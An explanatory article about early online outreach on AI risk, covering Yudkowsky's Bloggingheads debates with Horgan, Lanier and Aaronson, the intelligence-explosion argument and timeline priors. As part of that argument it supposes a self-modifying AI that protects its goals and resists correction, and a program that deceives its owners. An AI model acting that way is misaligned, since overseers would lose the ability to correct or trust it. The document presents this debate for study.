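# Video, podcast and online debate outreach on AI risk before 2014

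## Who was speaking, and where the recordings appeared

AI risk is the possibility that AI more capable than humans causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In the 2000s, few people argued publicly that anyone should be working on this problem, and those who did argued mostly in writing, on mailing lists and blogs and in a handful of papers. Mostly from 2008 on, they also talked over webcam with science writers and academics who doubted them, gave podcast interviews, held a debate in front of an audience and filmed answers to their readers' questions.

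Eliezer Yudkowsky appears in most of these recordings. He wrote about AI theory and human rationality, and worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to his biography at PIRSA, the archive of recorded talks at Canada's Perimeter Institute, he cofounded the organisation to do research and advocacy on self-improving AI and superintelligence. After failing for some years to interest other people in that work, he went back to explaining what he saw as the basics, which is why much of his writing from this period is about how to reason, with little about machines.

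Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was a critic from inside the same circle. According to the wiki entry *Overcoming Bias*, he and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts on a group blog until Yudkowsky and other contributors moved to the community site LessWrong in 2009. Hanson took smarter-than-human machines seriously but disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would happen once somebody built one. Luke Muehlhauser, a blogger and podcaster, became the Singularity Institute's executive director in late 2011 and ran it through its change of name.

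### The argument in four steps

The advocates' case, stripped down, goes like this:

1. Machines may come to exceed human intelligence.
2. Such a machine could improve its own design, and then use the improved design to improve it again.
3. Its goals need not be ours.
4. So its builders have to get the design right beforehand.

Yudkowsky based the first step on physics. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second and sends its signals at around 150 metres a second, which is very slow compared with electronics. No known physical law rules out a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, and such a mind would live through a subjective year in about half a minute. He thought software probably mattered more than hardware, and he saw no reason to believe that evolution had found the best possible design for general intelligence on its first attempt. This is the least contested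 of the steps, at least among people who think the brain is a physical system. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT and one of the skeptics Yudkowsky debated, says in the transcript of their 2009 conversation that he could find no objection to it in principle. The transcript has the incomplete title *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*.

The second step comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 raised the possibility of an "intelligence explosion". If designing machines takes intelligence, then a machine better at it than its designers could build a still better one, and further improvements would quickly follow. Yudkowsky and Hanson used the word FOOM for the extreme version, an explosion so fast and so local that one project leaves the rest of the world behind. Good's idea doesn't strictly require FOOM, since machines could improve one another over decades, across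 thousands of companies, and might still end up far more intelligent than us. Yudkowsky believed in the fast version, though, and opened his conversation with Aaronson by asking whether it wasn't obvious.

The third step of the argument doesn't require a machine that hates people, but newcomers tended to have trouble with it because films had led them to expect one. Yudkowsky asked his listeners to picture a huge space of possible minds, in which all human minds occupy one tiny dot. A mind from elsewhere in that space would want whatever its construction led it to want. The stock example is an AI that wants to maximise the number of paper clips in the universe. It bears people no ill will, but they are made of matter it can use. The example is a simplification, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that most possible minds want paper clips. He told Aaronson that most of them would have values that humans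 find merely uninteresting.

Yudkowsky argued that the design had to be right beforehand because engineers couldn't rely on their usual method of building a thing, watching it fail and fixing it. In his analogy, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he currently doesn't want people to die. A machine able to rewrite itself would likewise protect its existing goals, including the wrong ones, and resist anyone trying to correct them. If it had also become much more capable than its makers, they would be unable to correct it. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable, and he regarded building one as an unsolved research problem. He admitted that he couldn't turn the Gandhi analogy into a proof, because the standard mathematics of rational choice broke down when he applied it to a system that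 modifies the part of itself that does the modifying.

The steps play different roles in the argument, so skeptics' objections affect it in different ways. Someone who thinks human-level AI is thousands of years away hasn't refuted any of the steps, but has removed most of the reason to work on the problem now. Rejecting only a fast second step weakens the argument more than it might seem, because slow improvement gives people time to notice bad goals in weaker machines and learn from the mistakes. The "beforehand" in the fourth step therefore depends heavily on speed. The argument doesn't depend on consciousness or immortality, although both came up often.

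### Why Yudkowsky was not Kurzweil

Immortality came up because the institute's name included the word "Singularity", which most of the audience associated with someone else. The word covers several distinct ideas about a future break in technological progress, which Yudkowsky sorted into three schools. One is Good's intelligence explosion. Another goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that once greater-than-human minds arrived, the future would be impossible to foresee, much as nobody can see into a black hole. The third holds that technological change accelerates along curves smooth enough to forecast from.

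Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was the best-known member of that last school. A blogger's column reprinted in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008) summarized his forecasts as human-level AI by 2030 and, by 2045, machines so far ahead that people would look like insects beside them. Kurzweil wrote that the coming epoch was neither utopian nor dystopian, and he did discuss dangers, so calling him an optimist is a slight simplification. Still, the message that reached the public was that something good would arrive by a predictable date and bring very long lives to those who lived to see it.

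Like Kurzweil, Yudkowsky expected superhuman machines, but he disagreed with him about nearly everything that followed from that. He gave loose ranges of dates rather than specific years, as Kurzweil did. He thought the outcome depended on whether somebody solved a hard design problem first, and that no trend guaranteed anyone would. Kurzweil thought the steady growth of computing power made a good future predictable. Yudkowsky told Aaronson that this growth didn't help, because cheap computing lets people build an AI while understanding less of what they are doing.

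Audiences understandably missed this. The blogger who recommended Yudkowsky's 2008 conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier found his thoughts on the implications of AI well worth considering, but added that column on Kurzweil as if the two were making the same case. Anyone who found a recording through the word "Singularity" was likely to make the same mistake, so Yudkowsky often had to begin by explaining what he did not believe.

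### How a diavlog was made

Most of the conversations with skeptics appeared on Bloggingheads.tv, which the journalist Robert Wright and the political blogger Mickey Kaus launched on 1 November 2005. The site published "diavlogs", its word for video dialogues between two people shown side by side on a split screen. According to Time magazine, in the early programme two people from a pool of Wright, Kaus and their guests discussed the news for roughly an hour, several times a week. The New York Sun's *Two Bloggers Set Up a Web Site To Go Head to Head*, from November 2006, mentions bookcases, filing cabinets and air-conditioners in the background, and reports about 150,000 visitors a month. That figure predates the first AI conversation and covers the whole site, which was mainly political.

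"Science Saturday" was the site's weekly science episode, usually with one or both of the science writers John Horgan and George Johnson, and it ran until 24 December 2011. Horgan's *The End of Science* argues that the great discoveries are behind us, so a guest with large claims about the future could expect resistance. Guests included biologists, philosophers and the geneticist Craig Venter. The site lost some standing among scientists in September 2009, when four well-known science bloggers announced that they would not appear again because it had given creationists a platform without anyone to oppose them.

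One of those four was the science writer Carl Zimmer, who had described the format two years earlier, before his first appearance. In *From blogger to blogginghead*, Zimmer (2007) told his readers that each speaker stares into a computer camera while talking to the other by telephone, and that the two talk for an hour on whatever they choose. He and Horgan planned to record at midday on a Friday for the weekend slot, and he invited readers to send requests beforehand.

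The video and the conversation were therefore transmitted separately, and speakers could be unable to see each other. In *Ed & ERV on Bloggingheads*, the science writer Ed Yong (2008) found this odd. He could hear his partner, the blogger Abbie Smith, but couldn't see her. His laptop showed his own face, so an American woman's voice seemed to be coming out of his mouth. Viewers saw two people apparently facing each other in conversation. Other pairs may have been able to see each other, and neither Zimmer's account nor Yong's describes one of the AI recordings, but both accounts are first-hand and consistent with each other.

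Speakers were sometimes strangers to each other. The statistician Andrew Gelman talked with Yudkowsky in October 2009 and wrote afterwards, in *My bloggingheads conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009), that he had never known what Yudkowsky looked like.

Everyone used their own equipment in their own room, which caused problems. Josh Marshall, who ran the political site Talking Points Memo, had trouble concentrating on the discussion because he couldn't work the volume control on his headset. In *BloggingHeads Hanson & Wilkinson*, Hanson concluded after his diavlog with the writer Will Wilkinson that he needed a better camera and a more reliable phone line. He also thought an hour was short and would happily have talked all day. Aaronson and Yudkowsky had to repeat their diavlog after technical difficulties ruined the first attempt. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologised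 to his readers for not realising that the sun would set while he was speaking in the second.

The page for a conversation between Horgan and Adams (2011) gives 16 March as both the recording and posting date, while Yong's conversation appeared a couple of weeks after he recorded it. The site divided each diavlog into topics a few minutes long and put links to them under the video, so that viewers could jump to a particular part. Links could also include start and stop times, which let bloggers share excerpts. Where no transcript exists, the topic list is still evidence of what the speakers covered and in what order, though a heading such as "Microsoft's Clippy as pure expression of AI culture", from the Lanier episode, gives little idea of what was said.

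Registered users could comment under the video and in the site's forum. Yong cheerfully reported that at least one user thought he and Smith had wasted an hour of that user's life. The comments also allowed for corrections. In *Bloggingheads Is Up*, Zimmer (2007) asked readers to check his facts there, since he could not strike out a spoken error as he would a written one.

### The recordings

The table below lists the main recordings in which Yudkowsky took part. Hanson and Muehlhauser gave podcast interviews without him as well.

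The dates vary in precision. Horgan gives only the year 2008 for his conversation, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The date for the Lanier video is that of the blog post recommending it, so the video may have appeared somewhat earlier. Its length is the stop time in the blogger's link. MIRI's January announcement, *New Transcript* (2013), dates the conversation with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci to 2010. MIRI announced the Aaronson transcript in May 2013. Volunteers typed up both the Pigliucci and Aaronson transcripts. The month for the television panel comes from its catalogue number at PIRSA.

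In *October 28, 2009 Episode*, Cobb (2009) interviewed Yudkowsky for a podcast at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York. For *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, readers of the site submitted questions and voted on them, and Yudkowsky filmed his replies to the top ones in a single day. A transcript followed almost two years later. The book that collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's written exchanges also includes a transcript of their debate on the same question at the trading firm Jane Street.

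| Date | Speakers | Outlet | Length | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky and John Horgan | Bloggingheads | – | None known |
| Online by 2 November 2008 | Yudkowsky and Jaron Lanier | Bloggingheads | 84 min 43 s | None known; topic list only |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson | Bloggingheads ("Percontations" series) | – | Yes, 2013 |
| Recorded 4 October 2009, released 28 October | Yudkowsky and Stephen Euin Cobb | *The Future And You* (podcast) | 30 min | None known |
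| October 2009 | Yudkowsky, Hod Lipson and Cory Doctorow, with host Steve Paikin | *The Agenda*, TVO (television) | – | None known |
| Filmed 11 December 2009 | Yudkowsky, answering LessWrong readers | Online video | About 30 clips | Yes, 2011 |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky and Massimo Pigliucci | Bloggingheads ("Science Saturday") | – | Yes, 2013 |
| 2011 | Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson | Live debate at Jane Street | – | Yes, in their book |

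A dash means no stated length.

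## Yudkowsky with John Horgan and Jaron Lanier, 2008

In the two earliest diavlogs in the table, Yudkowsky spoke with critics who rejected his subject before he could get far into his argument. John Horgan thought the Singularity looked like a religion. Jaron Lanier thought that treating machines as possible minds was a mistake about people and led to bad software. Without transcripts, this account relies on Horgan's later recollection, another guest's memory of the first video, the topic list for the second, and comments from viewers, who took sides but often reported specific remarks.

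### The rapture of the nerds

Horgan had already seen one AI boom collapse. In 1984, at the technology magazine IEEE Spectrum, he edited an article by a computer scientist who predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. By his own account, quoted by the news site Mind Matters, an "AI winter" began that year, as innovation stalled and funding dried up. He later wrote *The Undiscovered Mind*, about how the human brain defies replication and explanation. In *John Horgan On The End Of Science*, Danaylov (2010) introduced him to listeners of a podcast about the Singularity as perhaps the best-known critic of both Kurzweil and the idea.

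The fullest description of what Horgan told Yudkowsky comes from Aaronson, who recalled the video about a year later at the start of his own diavlog with Yudkowsky. Aaronson said Horgan reacted as many people do when they first hear about the Singularity, which sounded to him like crazy science fiction or a religious fantasy in which everyone becomes immortal and a superintelligence brings either utopia or dystopia. Aaronson also mentioned "the rapture of the nerds", a joke that likens believers in the Singularity to Christians who expect God to lift them up to heaven. It isn't clear whether the phrase was Horgan's or Aaronson's, but a viewer who commented on the video also said Horgan accused Yudkowsky of having an apocalyptic religion, so Horgan evidently made the accusation in some form.

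Viewers' comments suggest that the two men also discussed the 1980s. Horgan recalled the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme to build intelligent computers, and Yudkowsky explained why he thought that decade's disappointments were a poor guide to the long run.

Several years later, in the introduction to a written interview with Yudkowsky for Scientific American, Horgan admitted that their conversation "didn't go well" because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. He now called Yudkowsky "no one's follower" and asked him how his views differed from Kurzweil's.

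Yudkowsky doubted that the first superhuman intelligence would come from people merging with machines. He pointed out that engineers had been making cars for a century before they could attempt a robotic exoskeleton for a horse, and that the horse would still lose a race against a car. He didn't expect neuroscience to supply the algorithms, just as the first aeroplanes didn't look like birds. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010. He had also stopped using the word "Singularity" because people had given it too many incompatible meanings.

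Horgan, still drawing partly on Kurzweil's ideas, asked whether Yudkowsky had a chance of becoming a superintelligent cyborg. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't want to be a cyborg, and asked why Horgan had added that detail. Two things can't both happen more often than one of them happens alone, so every extra detail makes a forecast less likely to come true, even when it makes the story more vivid. Critics who add immortality and cyborgs to the idea of self-improving AI therefore reject a much less likely claim than the one being made. Yudkowsky had similarly complained to Aaronson that people recognise a familiar fantasy and fill in the rest, whether or not anyone has told it to them.

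That is a fair complaint, but Horgan hadn't invented the association. Kurzweil had described this work as a spiritual quest and written that a new religion was needed. Yudkowsky called himself a transhumanist, and told Aaronson that people like him would have no qualms about leaving their DNA and carbon-based bodies behind, as long as they kept the same emotions and values. His answer when Horgan asked him about immortality could also reasonably make someone think of heaven. He said that the literal kind seemed hard, because living more than a few trillion years would require physicists to be wrong about the fate of the universe.

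Separating Yudkowsky from Kurzweil also does not fully answer the religion charge. "Escapist" fits Kurzweil's message better, since he promised good things on a schedule, while Yudkowsky insisted that outcomes were not good by default. But many apocalyptic movements have preached that disaster is coming and that a small group who understand the danger can avert it. A critic could say that Yudkowsky's message resembles theirs more than Kurzweil's does.

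One viewer called Horgan a sloppy thinker but thought he had beaten Yudkowsky if the debate was about the credibility of AI research. The viewer also warned that Yudkowsky would hear the religion charge again and needed an answer to it, because it was devastating, though somewhat illogical.

### What the religion charge can settle

In the written interview, Horgan said he had described the Singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and asked why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people."

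If somebody builds an AI that can do its own builders' work, whether it then improves itself enormously depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapists either way, so finding escapists among the people who believe it will is very little evidence about the algorithms. Yudkowsky compared this to asking whether there are goblins in the closet. A rational person opens the closet and looks, rather than rejecting the belief because it is childish, and will believe in goblins if there are any.

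This seems logically correct, but it also weakens the believers' testimony. Suppose a viewer gives an intelligence explosion a 5% chance before hearing from anyone. If a certain kind of person would preach it just as eagerly whether or not it will happen, then hearing them preach should leave the viewer at 5%, however much they wish for it and however sure they are. So Horgan's charge, where it is accurate, is a reason to ignore how confident and how numerous these people are. It isn't a reason to ignore their arguments, because the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

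That matters because most viewers of an hour-long video can't check the arguments. They have to decide whether to trust the speaker, and the speaker's motives are relevant to that. The charge can also affect the viewer's starting probability, the 5%. Prophecies that the world is about to end or that believers will live forever have a terrible record, so a new claim of that kind deserves a low starting probability. Horgan and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this claim is of that kind. It could instead belong with inventions that skeptics thought impossible, which have a better record. Choosing between such groups by resemblance alone isn't very reliable, so viewers eventually have to look at the content.

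Horgan could have made a stronger argument from his own past, when people who forecast AI in the 1980s were badly wrong. A record of failed forecasts counts against forecasters without any guessing about their psychology. It would have counted against Yudkowsky's dates, to the extent that he gave any (he told Aaronson one to ten decades, probably on the lower side). In the interview, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could say where the threshold for strong self-improvement lay, except that it shouldn't be far above the human level, since humans can do computer science. It therefore couldn't be known to be near or far. If he held to that, a poor record on dates would not weaken his main claim, which was about what happens after the threshold.

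### Explosion or fizzle

Yudkowsky gave Horgan a short version of that claim. Suppose an AI improves itself by an amount delta (δ). Now smarter, it finds a further improvement of k times δ, then one of k times that, and so on. If k stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements cascade and produce what Good called an intelligence explosion. If k is below 1, or soon falls below it, the improvements dwindle.

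The arithmetic is that of a geometric series:

δ + kδ + k²δ + k³δ + …

When k is below 1, the total cannot exceed δ/(1 − k). With k at 0.5, an AI that could improve itself forever would gain only twice its first improvement, and with k at 0.9, ten times. When k is above 1, the formula has no upper limit. After fifty rounds with k at 1.1, the total is about 1,160 times the first improvement, compared with just under 10 times for k at 0.9. A modest difference in k therefore separates a useful piece of software from something beyond human control, and it's hard to see how anybody could estimate k that precisely by reasoning alone.

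The model also leaves out much that Yudkowsky's fast version needs. The series counts rounds but not how long they take, so a k of 1.1 could mean an explosion within a week if each round takes an hour, or a long period of economic growth if each round takes two years and a new chip factory. k would also change over time, presumably falling as the easy improvements ran out or as the machine approached physical limits. Yudkowsky allowed for this by requiring an "extended regime" with k above 1, but he had no estimate of how far it would extend. The formula also gives no reason to expect the improvements to stay within one project.

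Nobody in 2008 could open this particular closet, because nobody had built such a machine. Yudkowsky thought that people could still peek through the crack of the door, by asking what else would be true in a world where self-improvement fizzles. He gave Horgan several examples:

- If humans could push AI up to the human level and no further, then efforts to improve chess programs should have brought diminishing returns once the programs passed the best humans. They didn't.
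- If intelligence ran into sharply diminishing returns near the human level, evolution should have struggled to improve hominid brains. But mutations with very small benefits tend not to spread through a whole population, so the mutations that did spread must have paid off well. Nor did hominids need exponentially bigger brains than chimpanzees.
- Besides being slow, the brain wastes energy. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses roughly a million times the minimum that physics requires at that temperature, and he doubted that the brain's software was any closer to optimal.

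This is decent evidence that intelligence well above the human level is possible, but weaker evidence about k. People wrote the chess programs and made the faster chips. The programs didn't redesign themselves, so the chess record measures the results of human effort. The point about mutations concerns reproductive success, and a hominid only slightly cleverer than its rivals could have had many more children. For k to exceed 1, the gains from being smarter have to grow faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and none of these examples compares the two. Yudkowsky did say that this was not a simple debate, and he referred readers to a longer paper of his, which he described as informal and "unfortunately probably still the best source out there".

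Even so, the exchange had moved from whether Yudkowsky resembled a preacher to a question that could be answered, and Horgan's charge isn't evidence either way on that question.

### Violence and malaria nets

A high k alone would make a machine powerful but not dangerous, so the case also needs the step about goals. Horgan objected to that step. He liked to think that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would realise that violence is stupid, and he asked whether he was naive.

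Yudkowsky followed the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume in holding that an action can be stupid relative to what somebody wants, but a basic want can't be stupid. On this view, an AI that wants paper clips makes no reasoning error by turning people into them. Humans often find violence stupid because the other side can retaliate or offer something in return for peace. According to Yudkowsky, those reasons disappear once one side can destroy the other regardless of how the other responds.

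Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, and if sufficiently clear thinking leads any mind to behave morally, Horgan's hope is sound. Yudkowsky listed this as one of several possibilities under which his institute's work "was never necessary in the first place". The others were that no intelligence explosion happens, and that the tricks engineers develop for controlling weaker AIs also work on stronger ones.

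Yudkowsky answered Horgan's complaint about distraction partly by comparing two possible worlds. He accepted that if Horgan was right, the money spent on the institute could have bought malaria nets. But in the other world, people buy the nets, the children grow up, and a badly designed AI kills them anyway. He considered both outcomes terrible mistakes, so the choice depended on which world was more probable, and he thought it was the second.

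The comparison is more honest than most fundraising, but it's incomplete. Even someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the probabilities needs to know whether a small nonprofit could do anything useful in 2008 about a machine that nobody knew how to build. If not, the nets are the better choice whether or not the catastrophe happens, since the children at least get some years of life. But someone who thinks a catastrophe has only a one in ten chance might still want a few people working on it, because so little money was going there. Horgan's list of neglected problems doesn't settle the question, because a great many people were already working on climate change and war.

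### Jaron Lanier's objections

Lanier knew more about computers than Horgan did and was harder to argue with. He had pioneered virtual reality and coined the term "virtual reality", and by 2008 he was working with Microsoft. He had also long been arguing about AI. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied to Lanier's essay *One Half a Manifesto* and quoted his view that AI as a whole "is based on an intellectual mistake". Kurzweil answered that skeptics can always focus on what computers can't do until computers match humans in every respect, and that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works.

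That is a good answer to a critic who thinks the machines fall short. It is less effective against Lanier if his complaint was that people were misdescribing the machines, because a list of achievements can't show that "intelligent" is the right word for what achieved them.

*A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* lists the topics of Yudkowsky's conversation with Lanier. They start with whether people are machines and whether machines can be people, then discuss the point of trying to explain consciousness and whether there is anything but quarks. Lanier next attacks the modern IQ test, Yudkowsky defends the "ideology" of AI research, and they finish on Clippy. No heading mentions goals, self-improvement or danger. The blogger who posted the list says they also talked about what AI would mean for humanity, so the risk may have come up, but it can't have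 taken up much of the 85 minutes.

#### Consciousness and humanism

According to viewers, Lanier held that nobody could explain consciousness by reducing it to simpler parts, and that it wasn't a phenomenon in the ordinary sense. He thought humanism rested on people being special. He didn't regard Yudkowsky as a humanist, though Yudkowsky protested that he was one. One viewer said that Yudkowsky kept the values of traditional humanism but dropped its metaphysics, which Lanier thought was indispensable.

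Yudkowsky, a reductionist, held that minds, like everything else, consist of physical parts obeying physical laws, and that consciousness remained unexplained because of human ignorance. He later told Horgan that the solution would look "embarrassingly obvious" in retrospect. In the diavlog he mostly pressed Lanier with questions. When he announced the video to his readers, he said it had turned into more of an interview than a dialogue and that he had been a little too reluctant to interrupt.

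Many viewers thought Lanier was invoking magic. One of them made a better case for him than he seems to have made for himself, using a conjecture about numbers that are the sum of three primes. The conjecture has held in so many cases that if you can't find the three primes for 20,145, you should assume you haven't looked hard enough. But no amount of this evidence suggests that North Dakota is the sum of three primes, because North Dakota isn't a number. Scientists have likewise explained so many puzzling objects that the next one probably has an explanation too. But if consciousness is that by which we perceive objects, and not an object itself, their record isn't evidence about it.

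The viewer wasn't sure that he agreed with this argument, but he thought it coherent. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't weaken the case for AI risk, which concerns a machine's behaviour, and that is an object like any other. A program with no inner experience could still design chips or deceive its owners. Lanier would also need to claim that nothing can act with great intelligence unless it is conscious, and viewers don't report him arguing for that. One viewer thought that Lanier might have been using "intelligent" to mean "conscious", which would explain why he considered the question of machine intelligence not worth discussing and why the two men made no progress.

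#### Clippy

Lanier's most practical objection was that believing in thinking machines affected programmers' work. One viewer summarised the argument unkindly but usefully, saying Lanier thought it better in practice to reject the idea because people who believed in it had written bad software and would probably write more. An example was Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office that guessed what users were doing and offered unwanted help. It has no connection with Yudkowsky's paper-clip example.

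The reasoning behind this has some merit. A programmer who sees a word processor as a tool tries to make it do what the user asks, while one who sees it as an early, rather stupid mind may make it guess what the user wants and then excuse the bad guesses as problems that will pass as the software improves. Lanier apparently distrusted people who rely on crude models of complicated things, and according to one viewer he applied this distrust to the financial crisis then under way.

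Another viewer could not believe that anyone would refrain from building superintelligent machines because of Clippy. Lanier's argument does fail as an argument about what is possible, because a belief can lead to bad software and still be true. Plenty of people wrote bad software because they expected computers to become faster, and they did become faster. But as an argument about how engineers should think, his argument was closer to Yudkowsky's own worries than the tone of the conversation or its reception suggests. Both men believed that AI researchers were attributing human qualities to programs that lacked them, a habit that Yudkowsky thought could get everyone killed and Lanier thought was already ruining software.

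Lanier also called the believers religious. Reetz, in *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off*, took this to be his main criticism: AI enthusiasts were so attached to escaping death, and so sure in advance that they could build a self-evolving intelligence, that they could no longer investigate or engineer anything objectively. This repeats Horgan's charge, adds a complaint about engineering, and has the same limits. Reetz considered Lanier by far the more religious of the two, because Lanier held that human consciousness stood apart from the rest of nature, and was surprised that Yudkowsky didn't make this obvious reply.

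#### Measuring intelligence

Lanier's attack on IQ tests sounds like a digression. According to one viewer, he objected that a three-digit score gives a false impression of precision. A commenter replied that this was a poor reason to round the scores, since you can discard a digit later but can't recover one you have already dropped.

The doubt does apply to one part of Yudkowsky's argument, though perhaps not a part that either of them discussed. An improvement "of size δ" assumes a scale for measuring improvements, and whether k is above or below 1 can depend on that scale. If an AI's test score rises by ten points, then nine, then eight, k is below 1 in points. But the same gains might let the AI do ten times as much useful research each time, and k would then look very different. Yudkowsky could reply that the choice of scale doesn't change what the machine can do, and that chess players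 lose to a strong program whether or not anybody has a theory of intelligence. That seems right, but δ and k only illustrate the dispute until somebody specifies what they measure.

### Who won

Most viewers who commented on Yudkowsky's announcement of the video thought Lanier had been evasive. They complained that he changed the subject, appealed to his own experience, and laughed at views he should have answered. One said he had previously found AI and Singularity people off-putting, but that watching Lanier fail to defend himself had made him more sympathetic to them. Several praised Yudkowsky's patience.

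These were mostly Yudkowsky's own readers, plus some newcomers who had followed the video to his blog, so the majority opinion is weak evidence of who won. One dissenter told him that he had lost, that his tools came from too narrow a range to match Lanier's breadth, and that his remark about being too reluctant to interrupt was an excuse. Another thought he lacked the mathematics and science to deal with Lanier. A viewer who had met Lanier years earlier heard the laughter as polite frustration. In this viewer's opinion, Lanier had decided early on that the two men shared too few premises to argue, and he kept saying that he had been having this discussion for decades.

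The same viewer asked everybody else why neither speaker had shifted his view, and why the audience hadn't either. Many of these readers admired Robert Aumann's theorem that, roughly, ideally rational people who start from the same prior probabilities and know each other's current estimates can't go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky and Lanier plainly didn't meet the theorem's conditions, and ordinary people never do. Still, one might have expected an audience that took such ideas seriously to shift slightly towards Lanier, a distinguished computer scientist, but most of the comments show them shifting away from him.

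Reetz was not a supporter of Yudkowsky and respected both men, but found their conversation as awkward as an old Japanese monster film. He called Lanier a priest who couldn't stop doing science in the basement, and Yudkowsky a scientist who couldn't help wanting to build a God.

One commenter thought the participants had misunderstood what they were arguing about. When Lanier called AI believers religious, Yudkowsky took him to mean that some belief of theirs was false, and kept asking which one. The commenter thought Lanier was objecting to the way they reasoned, not to any particular belief. On this reading, science works best when a problem has one unknown and many knowns, so that new knowledge builds on what is already known, and people who take on a question where half the material is guesswork can reason carefully at each step and still end up with something like theology.

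This is the best version of Lanier's case, and it applies to more than the believers' tone. Someone who is 80% sure of each of four steps, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion. Yudkowsky used the same rule against Horgan's cyborgs, so he could hardly object to it. His answer is in the later interview, where he wrote that ignorance implies "a wide credibility interval, not being certain that something is far away". A shaky chain of reasoning is a reason to doubt that a catastrophe will happen but not to assume safety, and a 41% chance of one would be alarming.

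Whether Lanier's method would be good enough depends on the speed of self-improvement, as does the need to get the design right beforehand. If k stays well above 1 and each round is short, researchers won't have time to work outward from the edge of what they know, and people will have to reason about the unknown in advance, however badly they do it. Lanier seems never to have said how fast he expected machines to improve, and he had little chance to in this conversation because Yudkowsky was asking him to name a false belief.

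## Yudkowsky with Scott Aaronson, 2009

Unlike Horgan and Lanier, Scott Aaronson accepted most of Yudkowsky's argument, but he doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the "not-too-distant future". Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had programmed ball-playing robots as a student, told Yudkowsky that if the idea was wrong, it was "certainly not obviously wrong". He also granted that the resulting machines might be to us as we are to ants.

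Aaronson had conceded a little less the year before. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Kurzweil's book, he doubted that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He argued that past a certain threshold, any computer can simulate any other, only faster or slower, so a superintelligence might be a very fast thinker whose history we could follow in slow motion. We could then understand it in principle, though that would do little to protect us from it.

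### Decades or millennia

Early on, Yudkowsky gave an estimate of one to ten decades, and Aaronson gave one of a few thousand years. Yudkowsky replied that this meant science had several times as far to go as it had come since Galileo. He added that nobody knows what a thousand years of science amounts to, because science hasn't existed that long.

Aaronson based his figure on AI's track record. In the 1960s, researchers treated computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate, and later realised they were competing with a billion years of evolution. He also drew on experience in his own field, where people can state a problem exactly, know what would count as a solution, and still have no idea how to find one. He had learned to look for easier questions that somebody would have to answer first, and to hedge when anyone asked how long the original problem would take. He knew that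 people he respected expected AI within decades, but he hadn't found a compelling reason to move his estimate towards theirs.

Neither man offered a calculation, but William Newman, a commenter on the 2008 post, did. He guessed from the number of genes that control the layout of a baby's brain that designing a machine that learns about as well as a baby is no more complicated than designing the Unix operating system. Engineers had produced systems like that within about a decade of getting affordable hardware, and on one estimate of the brain's computing power, the hardware for AI was about a decade away, which gives a date of roughly 2028. All of these inputs are disputable (genes may be a poor measure of how hard a design is to find), but a critic can at least identify which one is wrong.

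### What a logarithmic prior implies

Aaronson said his uncertainty was "in the exponent". AI might be hundreds of years away or tens of thousands, so his prior, the probabilities he assigned before weighing further evidence, was logarithmic. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who literally used such a prior should expect AI to take about as long again as it had already taken. If the field began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, as is usually assumed, that meant another 50 or 60 years.

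This needs more than a logarithmic prior. Let T be the total time from 1956 to human-level AI. A logarithmic prior gives the same weight to 10–100 years as to 100–1,000, to 1,000–10,000, and so on, which makes the probability density proportional to 1/T. There are infinitely many of these ranges, so their equal weights can't add up to 1, and statisticians call such a prior "improper". Learning that human-level AI hasn't arrived after 53 years rules out every T below 53 but leaves the infinite tail, so there is still no median.

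To get Yudkowsky's answer, one also has to assume that the present is a random point in the total duration. The fraction of the time that has already elapsed, 53/T, is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. T exceeds k times 53 years exactly when that fraction is below 1/k, so

P(T > 53k) = 1/k

With k = 2, there is an even chance that the wait will last more than another 53 years. A wait of more than 1,000 years means a total above 1,053, so k is about 19.9 and the chance is about 5%. In Bayesian terms, the random-point assumption multiplies the 1/T prior, which has no finite total, by a second factor of 1/T. The result, 1/T², does have a finite total, so these probabilities depend on that assumption.

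The result also depends on when the clock starts. Yudkowsky used both Dartmouth and Galileo as starting points in this conversation, and they give very different answers:

| Wait longer than | Chance, counting from 1956 (53 years) | Chance, counting from Galileo (about 400 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 53 years | 50% | 88% |
| 100 years | 35% | 80% |
| 1,000 years | 5% | 29% |
| 5,000 years | 1% | 7% |

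The random-point rule also takes no account of what is known about the state of the field. Yudkowsky made this point by joking that if AI took another 50 years, then two days before it arrived Aaronson would be estimating another 100 years.

Aaronson replied that a uniform prior over all exponents doesn't exist, and that he had only meant he couldn't choose between, say, a thousand years and ten thousand. He said he was willing to reason with explicit probabilities in limited domains where he understood the possibilities, but this wasn't one of them, and he had given a number "as a game".

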